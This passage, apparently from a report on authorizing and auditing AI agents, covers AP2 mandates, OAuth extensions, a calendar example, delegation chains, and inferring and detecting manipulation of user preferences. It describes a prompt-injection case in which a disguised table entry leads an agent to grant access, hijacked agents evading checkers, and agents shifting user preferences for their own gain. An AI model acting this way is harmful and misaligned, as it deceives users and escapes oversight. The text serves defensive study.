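AP2's documentation treats payments as one use of a broader method called Agent Authorization, which "could be applied more generally". The method has the same two stages as a purchase. In *mandate delegation*, the user signs a mandate that the agent has drafted. In *action authorization*, the agent presents the mandate to a *verifier*, which runs the kind of checks that merchants and credential providers run on purchases. For calendar actions, the verifier would be the calendar service.

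The verifier returns a signed receipt, as a merchant does for an order. After a successful action, the agent must narrow the mandate and often can't reuse it.

The receipt also affects what happens after a refusal. If the verifier does not support mandates or cannot evaluate a constraint, the agent may ask the user to approve the action directly, but if the mandate does not allow the action, the refusal is final.

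Developers can define new types of mandate for other actions, as well as new constraints. As with purchases, each constraint needs a name, a data format and a rule for checking it. The checking rule is the main obstacle to extending the method. Code can easily check that every recipient is on a list, but no algorithm can guarantee that two verifiers will agree on whether an email is polite. A language model could assess politeness, but AP2 requires deterministic code for its payment checks, and an email mandate would lose much of its value as evidence without that requirement.

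### Structured requests in OAuth

Many apps use OAuth 2.0 to get permission to read data such as a user's calendar. An authorization server obtains the user's consent and gives the app a token, which the server holding the data then accepts. Ordinary OAuth permissions are coarse, such as read access to a whole profile.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) added a way to make more specific authorization requests, such as a transfer of 45 euros to a named merchant, or read access to one folder and write access to one file. It is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, so it has official standing that most proposals for AI agents lack.

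A request has a type, plus fields for things like actions and kinds of data. When a field has several values, they multiply. A request to "read" and "write" a user's "contacts" and "photos" covers

2 actions × 2 kinds of data = 4 permissions.

An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos must list these permissions in two separate objects. If an agent's language model drafts them as a single object, the user also grants permission to write contacts and read photos. The resulting token is valid, so the user can only notice the error on the consent screen.

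Several examples in the specification concern actions other than payments. One gives a third party access to one year of someone's tax records for 30 days. Another lets an app obtain signatures on two documents, a credit contract and an insurance policy covering the credit payments. The request contains a hash of each document, which prevents the app from swapping in a different contract after the user consents but doesn't establish that the user read or wanted the insurance policy.

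The specification requires servers to refuse any type or field they do not recognize. Apps therefore have to know the types in advance. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for apps to look up descriptions of the types instead of relying on separate agreements. Lodderstedt and colleagues also note that there is no standard way to tell whether one request would grant more authority than another. For example, permission to "write" includes permission to "read" on some services but not on others. This becomes a problem when one agent delegates part of its task to another, because someone has to check that the second agent gets no more authority than the first.

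### Turning plain language into permissions

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth with a *delegation token*. The user's login service issues a token that identifies the user, and a second token identifies the agent. The user then signs the delegation token, which refers to both of these tokens and contains the agent's limits and an expiry date. An airline that receives it can verify whom the agent represents before accepting a booking.

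South and colleagues distinguish *task scoping*, which limits what the agent does, from *resource scoping*, which limits the files, accounts and tools it can use. They recommend starting with resource scoping, because software can list resources and enforce the list even if someone tricks the agent. In their example, a user allows an agent to read and write the folders about "projectAlpha", but not the folders with financial information. A language model converts this into a list that allows the project folders and blocks one called "financials2023". The user then reviews the list, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

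South and colleagues include the review because they do not consider natural language reliable enough to be the only policy. But the user may not notice a mistake during the review, such as the model allowing access to the project's budget because it is in a folder called "planning". South and colleagues do not measure how reliably models make these conversions and leave that to future work.

Resource limits also say little about the quality of the work. An agent with permission to edit a report can fill it with errors.

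### Which proposals have official standing

Most other proposals for authorizing agents are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless renewed. Publication as a draft does not mean the IETF endorses the idea.

In *The Intent Token*, Williams (2026) proposes a signed token that declares a class of action and its limits. A program called a gate checks each action against the token before it happens and blocks any that do not fit. In Williams's example, the token lets an agent trade US stocks during market hours, in orders of up to $5 million. The proposal is an individual draft without official standing, and Williams has applied for a patent on the framework behind it.

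The gate detects and blocks only deviations from the declared limits, although Williams states that it does so for any deviation from the declared intent, whatever the cause. A hijacked trading agent could still make bad choices within those limits, just as a hijacked shopping agent could. Acharya acknowledges the same weakness in the blockchain design.

Four other proposals are also individual drafts without official standing:

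- Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, analyze threats and list requirements, but do not define a protocol. All four authors work at Huawei.
- Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, adds OAuth fields for the agent's task, its limits and the human oversight it needs.
- *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines existing OAuth extensions with evidence of the user's consent.
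- White (2025), in *AAuth*, lets an agent explain in plain language why it wants a permission. A hijacked agent could use this feature to write a persuasive excuse.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is closer to becoming a standard. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own document in September. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the subject, so this is not yet a standard either. The draft recommends ways to apply existing standards to agents and does not define new protocols.

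### Declining meetings that clash with school pickup

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Decline meetings that clash with school pickup, but never my manager's." The user has to be at the school from 2:45 to 3:30 on school days. No published standard has a mandate for this, but a developer could write one using AP2's general model. A meeting overlaps with pickup if

start < 3:30 and end > 2:45.

| Part of the request | Constraint | Who can check it | What remains a matter of judgment |
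|---|---|---|---|
| "Decline" | The agent may only send a "declined" response | Calendar service | Whether to decline one meeting or the whole weekly series, and what to write in the reply |
| "meetings that clash" | The meeting overlaps with pickup | Calendar service | Whether travel time counts |
| "school pickup" | 2:45 to 3:30 on listed school days, until the end of term | The user, when signing | What to do when school closes early or another parent can go |
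| "never my manager's" | The organizer's account is not the manager's | Calendar service, using an account the user confirmed | Whether this covers meetings the manager only attends |

The user reads these constraints on a trusted surface and signs them. When an invitation arrives, the agent signs a request to decline that meeting and sends it to the calendar service with the user's mandate. The service compares the request with the mandate, then either records the response or refuses. Four invitations show how well the constraints match what the user meant.

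| Invitation | Organizer | Overlaps? | May the agent decline? | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget review, 3:00–4:00 | A colleague | Yes | Yes | Decline |
| One-to-one, 3:00–3:30 | The manager | Yes | No | Keep |
| Client meeting, 2:00–2:45 | A colleague | No | **No** | Decline, because the drive takes 15 minutes |
| Strategy meeting, 2:30–3:30 | The manager's assistant | Yes | **Yes** | Keep |

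In the last two cases the calendar service applies the constraints correctly and gets the wrong result. The user could fix both by adding 15 minutes of travel time and the assistant's account, but only if they thought of them. A more capable agent might spot these problems while drafting the mandate and ask the user about them, but a verifier couldn't tell from the signed mandate whether the agent had done so.

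The constraints also limit the agent without requiring it to do anything. An agent that ignores every invitation breaks none of the constraints, even though the user asked it to decline the invitations that clash. Checking each action can prevent the agent from declining the wrong meetings, but it can't catch the meetings the agent should have declined and didn't. To find those, someone has to check every invitation against the rule afterwards. A shopper soon notices that no shoes have arrived, but a parent may not learn of a missed decline until a colleague calls at 3:00 to ask where they are.

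The calendar service can do most of this checking but has little reason to, since it loses nothing if the user misses a meeting. The company that runs the service may also make the agent, in which case its receipts are weaker evidence in a dispute with the user. The colleague who receives the decline can't see the mandate. The user is therefore the main person with a reason to look through the log. Checking would also reduce the user's privacy, because an employer that runs the calendar service would learn when the user collects their child.

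### What happens when agents delegate to other agents

Jiang and colleagues describe how a user's meaning can disappear when one agent passes part of a task to another. A request in ordinary language becomes a structured goal, then a set of constraints, then instructions, and finally the parameters of a single tool call. By the end, it may be impossible to reconstruct what the user meant.

Suppose the user's main agent tells a scheduling agent to "keep 2:45 to 3:30 free on school days". This summary of the request is reasonable but leaves out the manager, so the scheduling agent declines the manager's one-to-one, as its instructions imply. Nobody has attacked the system or altered a message. Some software makes such omissions more likely. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft framework that developers can configure to pass each agent only the previous agent's response, not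 the full conversation.

A malicious agent in the chain could cause the same harm by deliberately deleting the exception. Encrypted connections between agents do not prevent this, because the malicious agent has to decrypt the request to work on it.

Jiang and colleagues recommend attaching the user's original limits to every instruction that agents derive from them. An agent that rewrites the instruction may narrow its authority but never widen it. The service that carries out the action then checks it against the original limits, even if other software has already done so, because an attacker might have bypassed the earlier checks. In the example, the calendar service would find the exception for the manager's account in the signed mandate and refuse to decline the invitation. But if the user mentioned the exception in conversation and the main agent left it out of the mandate, the calendar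 service can't enforce it.

Cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a language model may choose how much authority to pass on. If the model shares the wrong folder from those it is allowed to share, it has still passed on only part of its authority, so cryptography doesn't prevent the mistake.

Limits on each agent also fail to control the total. Williams requires that a sub-agent's authority be a subset of the authority of the agent that delegates to it. Suppose an agent may send up to 20 party invitations and gives three sub-agents a limit of 20 each. Each limit is within the original one, but together the sub-agents can send

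3 × 20 = 60 invitations.

*Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this problem for organizations. Before an agent acts, the paper's protocol checks a current record of who may do what, reserves the action's share of any overall limit, and issues a single-use credential. Someone has to maintain that record and keep it available, which is more realistic for a company than for a parent organizing a party.

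Canceling permission becomes harder as well, because the user may not know which agents have received it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that can cancel one link in a chain of delegation. An agent keeps its access if it has valid permission through another chain, so a family's shared scheduling agent could keep working for one parent after the other cancels its permission. AP2's current version does not cover delegation between agents.

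### When no outsider has a reason to check

For files, email and most calendar changes, no outsider has both the information and the incentive to check what the agent does. Users could instead rely on an independent checker, approve a statement of the agent's purpose, or have the agent ask before it acts.

An independent checker is software that sits between the agent and its tools, ideally run by a company other than the agent's maker. It can inspect every action, which would tire a human reviewer. Williams's gate works this way and is designed to finish each check within five milliseconds. That is enough time to compare a recipient with a list, but too little for a large language model to read an email and judge its tone. A slower checker could use a model, but hidden text in the email might fool the checker as well as the agent. The checker must also control every route to the tool, since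 Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to bypass it by contacting the tool directly. It also needs access to the user's mail or calendar, so the user has to trust another company with that data.

The data company Databricks has built a system that checks an agent's actions against a declared purpose. *Permission isn't purpose*, by Sinha and Zaharia, describes an agent whose task is to check the quality of a customer table and post a summary to a dashboard. The agent also has a tool for granting people access to tables, which it needs for other jobs. An attacker puts a request in the table, disguised as a system message, to give an outside auditor access. Without a declared purpose, the agent grants the access and logs it as routine audit activity.

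With a declared purpose, the system allows the agent to read the table, asks a person before the agent posts to the dashboard, and refuses to grant access. The agent can draft the purpose, but a person must approve it. The agent cannot remove or loosen the resulting policy. Even if it adds a more permissive policy with the user's approval, the original refusal still applies.

This is one demonstration by the company that built the system, so it shows that the method can stop such an attack but not how often it would. The method is also fairly blunt, because it uses the purpose to give each tool a single verdict. A calendar agent with the purpose "resolve pickup clashes" would need its decline tool, and could then also decline the manager's meeting. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that their method does not control what passes through the actions it allows. Their agent could, for example, include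 customers' phone numbers in the dashboard summary. For agents that run without a person present, the owner fixes the purpose when designing the agent. If the owner is a company, the purpose is what the company wanted, which may differ from what the user declared.

Asking the user is the best way to settle matters of judgment, such as whether to miss the manager's meeting just this once. But South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. They suggest using rules for common cases and asking only about rare or sensitive ones, though the system may misjudge which cases are sensitive. Jiang and colleagues point out that if the agent decides when to ask, a hijacked agent can skip the question. In the Databricks system, the policy pauses the action, so the agent doesn't decide whether the person sees it.

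These methods work better together than alone. For email, a checker could allow messages to a user's regular contacts and ask about any new recipient. For contracts, the agent could prepare the document and leave the user to sign it. Developers can also give other actions some of the features that make purchases safe. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, or a mail service holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, the user has time to catch a mistake that the checks missed.

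## What an agent's choices can reveal about the preferences behind them

Signed records and receipts don't show why an agent picked one permitted action over another. An auditor could try to infer the preferences the agent follows from many of its purchases. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of inference with people's choices, and its basic limit is that very different preferences can produce the same choices.

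### Why behavior fits many different preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that watches a person and tries to learn what that person wants. They describe the person in two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns those values into behavior, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and habits. The person's behavior, π, is a complete list of what they would do in every situation, so

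p(R) = π.

The machine can observe an agent's behavior (π), but it has to infer both the agent's preferences (R) and how the agent turns them into behavior (p). For example, at least four explanations fit a user who buys leather shoes whenever a shop offers both leather and mesh.

| Explanation | Value of leather | Value of mesh | How the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes leather | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value |
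| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Buys leather regardless of value |
| Dislikes leather | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value |
| Prefers mesh | 0 | 1 | Buys leather out of habit |

All four predict the same purchase every time. The argument that nothing in the behavior can settle the matter has four steps:

1. Any reward function fits any behavior, because some planner will always connect them. The planner can simply ignore R and output π.
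2. More observation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann let the machine know π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and the problem remains.
3. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so it can't be much shorter than π itself. The first three explanations in the table add only a line or two of code to π, which makes them about as short as possible.
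4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is longer. It has to specify each of the person's biases and how strong it is, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step but do not prove it, and their result assumes a programming language without built-in shortcuts for the right answer. The first explanation in the table may be correct for shoes. If it applied to everything a person does, people would never make mistakes, and the traveler with the extremely long layover would have wanted one.

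Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even settle whether the user loves leather or hates it. If a pair (p, R) fits the behavior, so does (−p, −R), which describes someone who wants the opposite and consistently acts against that desire, and the two descriptions are about equally long. A machine that acts on its guess could therefore serve the user badly. Whatever it does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

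People still judge one another's preferences every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which desires are likely and which behavior is roughly sensible, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone.

Declarations depend on such an assumption too. Saying "no leather" is also something the user does, so it belongs to π, and a perverse enough planner could produce it even if the user wanted leather. It becomes evidence of a preference once the listener assumes that people usually mean what they say about shoes. To read preferences from order history, an agent has to assume that people usually buy what they want. That seems less safe, because people also buy gifts, respond to sales and settle for what is in stock.

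### Auditing an agent is easier than reading a user

An auditor trying to identify which preference model an agent used faces a version of the same puzzle. An agent that buys the mesh pair could be following the declaration competently or the order history badly. But the auditor only needs to know which of a few inputs the purchase depended on, not what the agent ultimately wants or whether it wants anything. The auditor can test this by running the agent again with a different input, which isn't possible with a user's past choices.

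Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the same choice could come from opposite preferences. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely combination can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the players will show their cards and the better hand will win. She may have called because she wants money and her cards make a win likely, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his confidence makes a loss likely.

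Reading Alice's decision procedure would settle the question only if its labels mean what they appear to mean, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behavior. Similarly, an agent could log "chosen because the user asked for no leather" regardless of what had produced the choice. The alternative is to watch Alice when she already knows Bob's cards, because then the two goals lead to different actions. An auditor can create the equivalent situation for a shopping agent.

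### How much each purchase tells an auditor

Suppose the auditor is comparing two possibilities. Either the agent follows the declaration (D), or it follows a model inferred from order history (H). Each choice is between two products, and the agent picks the one its model favors 90% of the time. The evidence from one purchase is the ratio

P(purchase | D) / P(purchase | H),

and the auditor multiplies the previous odds of D over H by this number.

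When both models favor mesh and the agent buys mesh, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the auditor learns nothing. When the declaration favors mesh, the history favors leather and the agent buys mesh, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Three such results in a row give

9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

An auditor who started with even odds between D and H is now 99.9% sure that the agent follows the declaration (D). An auditor who started out thinking H was ten times as likely as D now favors D by about 73 to 1.

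Ordinary use supplies this evidence slowly. If the models disagree in one session in twenty, three disagreements take 60 sessions on average, and the other 57 provide no evidence. There is a 42% chance that 60 sessions will contain fewer than three disagreements. To be 95% sure of seeing three, the auditor would need 124 sessions, which is more than two years of weekly shopping. An auditor who designs the cases can make the models disagree in every case and could finish in an afternoon.

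The result also depends on how reliably the agent follows its own model.

| How often the agent follows its model | Odds from one disagreement | Consecutive results needed for at least 729 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 6 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 17 |

Even if an agent that follows the declaration matches it in 90% of cases, it will match three times in a row only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Each miss divides the odds that the agent follows the declaration by 9, so after two matches and a miss the odds are 9 to 1, and the auditor needs more cases.

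Multiplying the odds is valid only if the agent's mistakes are independent. If the agent misreads one shop's label, running it on that page three times repeats the mistake and adds little evidence, so the auditor should vary the products and shops. The calculation also assumes that the agent follows one model throughout. A real agent might follow the declaration on price and the order history on material, so price tests would provide little evidence about how it treats leather.

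A choice between two products doesn't necessarily rule out the seller's influence either, because the seller may also be promoting the mesh pair. The earlier example with three pairs of shoes avoids this problem, since the declaration, the history and the seller's page each point to a different pair. If the agent follows its model 90% of the time and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two pairs, buying mesh gives odds of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 to 1 against each rival explanation.

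### Changing one input at a time

An *intervention test* changes one input to the agent, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the action changes. Write the agent's action as

A = f(d, h, s, ε),

where d is the declaration, h is the history, s is the seller's persuasive content, and ε is everything else, including stock, prices and any randomness in the agent. A test of the declaration compares f(d, h, s, ε) with f(d′, h, s, ε), where d′ is a different declaration. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the general definition behind this test. An agent *responds to* a variable if setting that variable to some other value would change the agent's decision in at least one situation.

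A changed purchase in just one situation proves that the agent responds to the declaration, but an unchanged purchase shows only that it didn't respond in that situation. For example, if leather is sold out, even a perfectly obedient agent buys mesh both times.

Many agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a tester usually has to compare frequencies:

effect = P(mesh | do(d), h, s) − P(mesh | do(d′), h, s).

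The "do" means that the tester sets the declaration instead of waiting for users to make it. Users who ask for no leather probably own less of it, so ordinary records mix the effect of their request with the effect of their history. Suppose an agent buys mesh in 90 of 100 runs when the tester forbids leather, and in 15 of 100 when the tester asks for it. The effect is 0.75. If the figures were 90 and 88, the effect would be 0.02, which could easily be chance, and the declaration would seem to make little difference.

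The direction of the declaration's effect also matters. If an agent buys leather when told not to and mesh when told to buy leather, its choices depend completely on the declaration but violate it every time.

Different versions of the test bear on different claims about a purchase.

| What the tester changes | What the tester watches | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration, from "no leather" to "leather" | The purchase | Dependence |
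| The order history, from mostly leather to mostly mesh | The purchase, which should stay the same because the user has settled the material | Dependence |
| The seller's persuasion, with the product facts unchanged | The purchase | Freedom from manipulation, as regards the agent's reading of the declaration |
| The seller's persuasion, with the product facts unchanged | What users declare | Freedom from manipulation, as regards the declaration itself |
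| The user's request, from "refund" to "store credit is fine" | The mandate the agent drafts | Translation |

No version of the test provides evidence about where the preferences came from, because the tester supplies the declaration. Checking compliance doesn't require an intervention, since software can compare the order with the record, but a tester can create situations that make compliance difficult.

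Holding the other inputs fixed is hard. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades without using their race. The prediction can still respond to race through the applicant's high school, so the designers have to remove the school as well. Similarly, a tester who deletes a user's leather orders may leave behind a stored profile that lists leather as a preference. The declaration can also change the seller's page, because a shop may show different promotions when the search is for non-leather shoes. The tester can isolate the agent's response by replaying an identical page, but has to let the page change to learn what will happen to real users.

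### When an agent gains by changing its user

A seller's page can change a purchase by giving honest information, so the change alone doesn't show manipulation. One way to look for manipulation is to ask who gains from the user's change of mind.

Everitt and colleagues analyze this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if controlling it is a way to earn more reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the thing in question, to the reward. In their example, a system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. For a shopping agent that earns commission, the path might be

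recommendation → user's preferences → purchase → commission.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model, based on the user's original opinions, so that the system gains no reward by changing the user's opinions. A shopping agent's provider could similarly score the agent against what the user declared before the conversation began.

An accurate diagram with no such path rules out the incentive, while one with the path shows that the incentive is possible, though the agent may not have learned to act on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives, which concern what would benefit an ideal agent, from intentions, which concern why an agent acted as it did. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for intent by checking whether a system adapts to preserve its influence. For example,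 if users stopped reacting to countdown clocks and the agent switched to flattery, that would be evidence of planning.

An agent with no incentive to change a user's preferences may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat these preferences as *delicate*, meaning that designers can't easily specify what they should be and an agent could easily abuse them. They remove the incentive by training the agent only on the reward that doesn't pass through the preferences. Their method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. It also needs a trustworthy causal model, because experiments generally can't separate the reward that passes through the preferences from the reward that doesn't beyond a single step.

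An auditor would have to learn from the provider what the agent's training rewarded. Even then, the diagram describes the agent's design and doesn't show what happened to one user before one purchase.

### Measuring influence against a baseline

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence by comparison. Let θ₀, θ₁, … be the user's preferences at each step, π the agent's way of behaving, and π₀ a policy of doing nothing. The agent influences the user if

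P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

In other words, the user's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed without the agent.

An agent that pays attention only to current preferences can find such influence worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them turns him into someone who does. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is

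−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measured this effect in simulation in an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They compared systems that recommend content to simulated users whose preferences change with what they see. They scored each system by the preferences users had at the time, by those users started with, and by those users would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

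| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with a penalty for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term system scored best by users' current preferences and worst by both baselines. Anyone who looked only at current preferences would have chosen the system that changed its users' preferences most. The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Carroll and colleagues deliberately set it up so that shifting preferences would be rewarded, and real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

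A baseline can show that an agent changed someone's preferences, but not that the change was wrong. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's conversion can seem desirable when a different story is told with the same mathematics. Similarly, a false stock notice and a truthful explanation of why mesh dries faster could shift a user's preferences by the same amount.

A baseline also doesn't settle which preferences an agent should serve. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. They compare eight rules for such cases and find flaws in all of them. Serving the user's initial preferences can lock her into them. Serving her final preferences leaves the assistant free to change them. Allowing only behavior that every possible version of her would prefer to inaction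 is safer, but often leaves the assistant unable to do anything.

Other accounts therefore look at the means and purpose of influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) allows that influence can be ethical if it is open, advances the user's goals and lets the user knowingly refuse. The truthful explanation meets these standards, but the false notice doesn't. An auditor needs a comparison to show that the notice changed the declaration and a judgment about whether the user would accept how it did so.

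### Why a manipulated declaration looks sincere

Suppose two users each ask an agent for non-leather shoes under $120 and say that returns don't matter. One has never cared about returns, while the other cared until seeing a false notice that only one pair was left. They sign identical mandates, and the agent buys each of them the same final-sale shoes.

If the two users also have the same order history and saw the same page, the agent received the same inputs in both cases. The probability of any action it takes is therefore the same:

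P(A | d, h, s, sincere) = P(A | d, h, s, manipulated).

The ratio is 1, as it was when the two preference models agreed, so even a thousand more tests of the agent would not tell these users apart. A saved copy of the page would prove that the notice was false, but not that the notice changed anyone's mind, since the sincere user saw it too.

A definition of manipulation based on the user's true preferences has the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behavior serves that function badly. The second user's behavior fits this description, but it also fits someone who now sincerely wants a bargain more than a refund. The auditor would have to know the user's reward function already to choose between the two explanations.

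A record from before the influence can tell the two users apart. If the agent asks what each user wants before showing any seller's page, the second user's first declaration will include returns and the later one will not. This shows that the declaration changed after the notice, but not necessarily because of it, since the user might have remembered that the shop is an hour's drive away.

A comparison between groups can estimate the notice's effect. Imagine that 100 users who want returnable shoes see the page with the notice, while 100 similar users see it without. If 30 in the first group drop the condition on returns and 5 in the second do, the notice caused about

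30 − 5 = 25

of the 30 changes, assuming it didn't make anyone keep the condition. For any one of those 30 users, the probability that the notice was responsible is about 25/30, or 83%. That may be enough to condemn the notice, but it can't identify the five users who would have changed their minds anyway.

The choice of baseline also determines which influences an auditor can detect. If the baseline is a declaration the user made this morning, the auditor can detect the effect of a countdown clock shown this afternoon, but not of a shop that has promoted leather to the user for years. Carroll and colleagues (2023) note that using a person's initial state as the baseline makes every change look suspicious, although people also change without being manipulated and often benefit from changing. They also question what "without the recommender" should mean as a baseline, since the alternative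 could be random content, a competitor's system or no platform at all.

### If preferences are always partly constructed

Baselines face a deeper objection if, as Kanwal and Tran argue, people often form preferences when asked for them. The preferences people express can depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After a difficult choice, people often come to value what they picked more and what they rejected less. Recording a user's preferences before the seller gets involved therefore also influences them. If no preference is free of influence, there seems to be nothing to contrast a "manipulated" preference with.

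The best reply is that a baseline doesn't have to be untouched. It only has to be a specified alternative. An auditor can ask whether a user would have declared the same thing on a page without the false notice, even if both pages help to construct the answer. Kanwal and Tran's own proposal for limiting influence has this form. They compare the user's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a reference policy, π₀:

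Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where d measures the distance between two sets of preferences. They then limit both the total of Δ over time and its size at any one step. The reference policy depends on the context. It might be minimal intervention for some systems, and a human tutor for an educational one.

False claims are easier to deal with. Kanwal and Tran also propose that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The notice about the last pair violates this requirement if the shop has forty pairs in the warehouse. An auditor can check this in the stock records without knowing what the user really wanted.

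The objection still applies when every version of the question is accurate. Suppose a user accepts a pair of shoes when told that "92% of buyers kept these shoes" but declines them when told that "8% of buyers sent them back". Neither wording is the natural baseline, so an auditor can show that the wording determined the answer, but not which answer was the user's own. The agent should ask both ways and treat the preference as unsettled if the answers conflict.

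Verification is harder still when a user has relied on an agent for a long time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of *preference laundering*, in which a system gradually shapes a user's wishes toward its own objectives while appearing to serve those wishes. After a year of this, even a new declaration would reflect the agent's influence. An auditor would need records from before the user adopted the agent, or a comparison with similar users who never did. Even those might not be a good standard. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect something like addiction. A user who asks an agent to help them stop gambling, for example, wants their preferences to change.

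## Experiments on how well people can state what they want

Checking an agent against its user's declared preferences protects the user only if the declaration matches what the user wants. Experiments suggest that many people's preferences can be inferred more accurately from a handful of their choices than from their own descriptions, which is the best argument for letting agents infer preferences from choices.

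### Lottery choices and written instructions

Ellis and Huang asked 267 US adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each person then wrote a prompt, or plain-language instructions, for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Ellis and Huang used Claude Opus 4.5 to build two agents for each person, and gave one the 13 choices and the other the prompt. Each person then made 13 new choices, which the agents tried to predict. Participants had a reason to take care over both the first 13 choices and the prompt, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that either agent picked.

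| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% with prompts and 74% with choices is statistically significant but small, at less than half a decision out of 13. It looks larger when compared with the 65% scored by an agent that knew nothing about the person, since a prompt added six points to that score and the choices added nine. The results also varied a lot from person to person, with choices working better for 46% of people, prompts for 28%, and the two tying for the rest.

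Two choices were enough to match a prompt if the lotteries were similar in value, or if the pairs tested for a well-known inconsistency called the common ratio effect. The agent learned little from easy choices, since nearly everyone picks the same lottery when one is plainly better.

In one test of that effect, people choose between a sure prize M and an 80% chance of a larger prize H. They also choose between a 25% chance of M and a 20% chance of H. Someone who maximizes expected utility, u, and gets no utility from winning nothing takes the sure prize only if

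u(M) > 0.8 u(H).

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u(M) > 0.2 u(H), so that person should also prefer the 25% chance of M. Yet people often take the sure prize in the first choice and the 20% chance of H in the second. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four inconsistencies of this general kind in each person. Each one lowered the accuracy of the agent with the prompt by about 4.1 points, and of the agent with the choices by about 2.6. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Giving an agent a written rule instead of choices seems to reduce accuracy most for people whose preferences don't follow a simple rule.

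### Why AI-written prompts closed the gap

Claude wrote its prompts using the same 13 choices and writing instructions that the participants had. An agent that received only one of these prompts did about as well as an agent that received the choices themselves, so a written prompt can convey nearly all the useful information in the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants', and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words.

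Another possibility is that people don't know their preferences well enough to describe them. Claude had no access to anyone's feelings about risk and only summarized a record of behavior. The participants had that record too, but they may not have noticed the pattern in it. Help with writing would solve the first problem but do little for this one, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The quality of the summary also matters. GPT-5.4's predictions were 71% accurate with its own prompts and 74% accurate with Claude's.

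People were also poor judges of which agent served them better. Each participant had to hand some decisions to one of the two agents. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most were trying to choose well, since 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

### From lotteries to shopping

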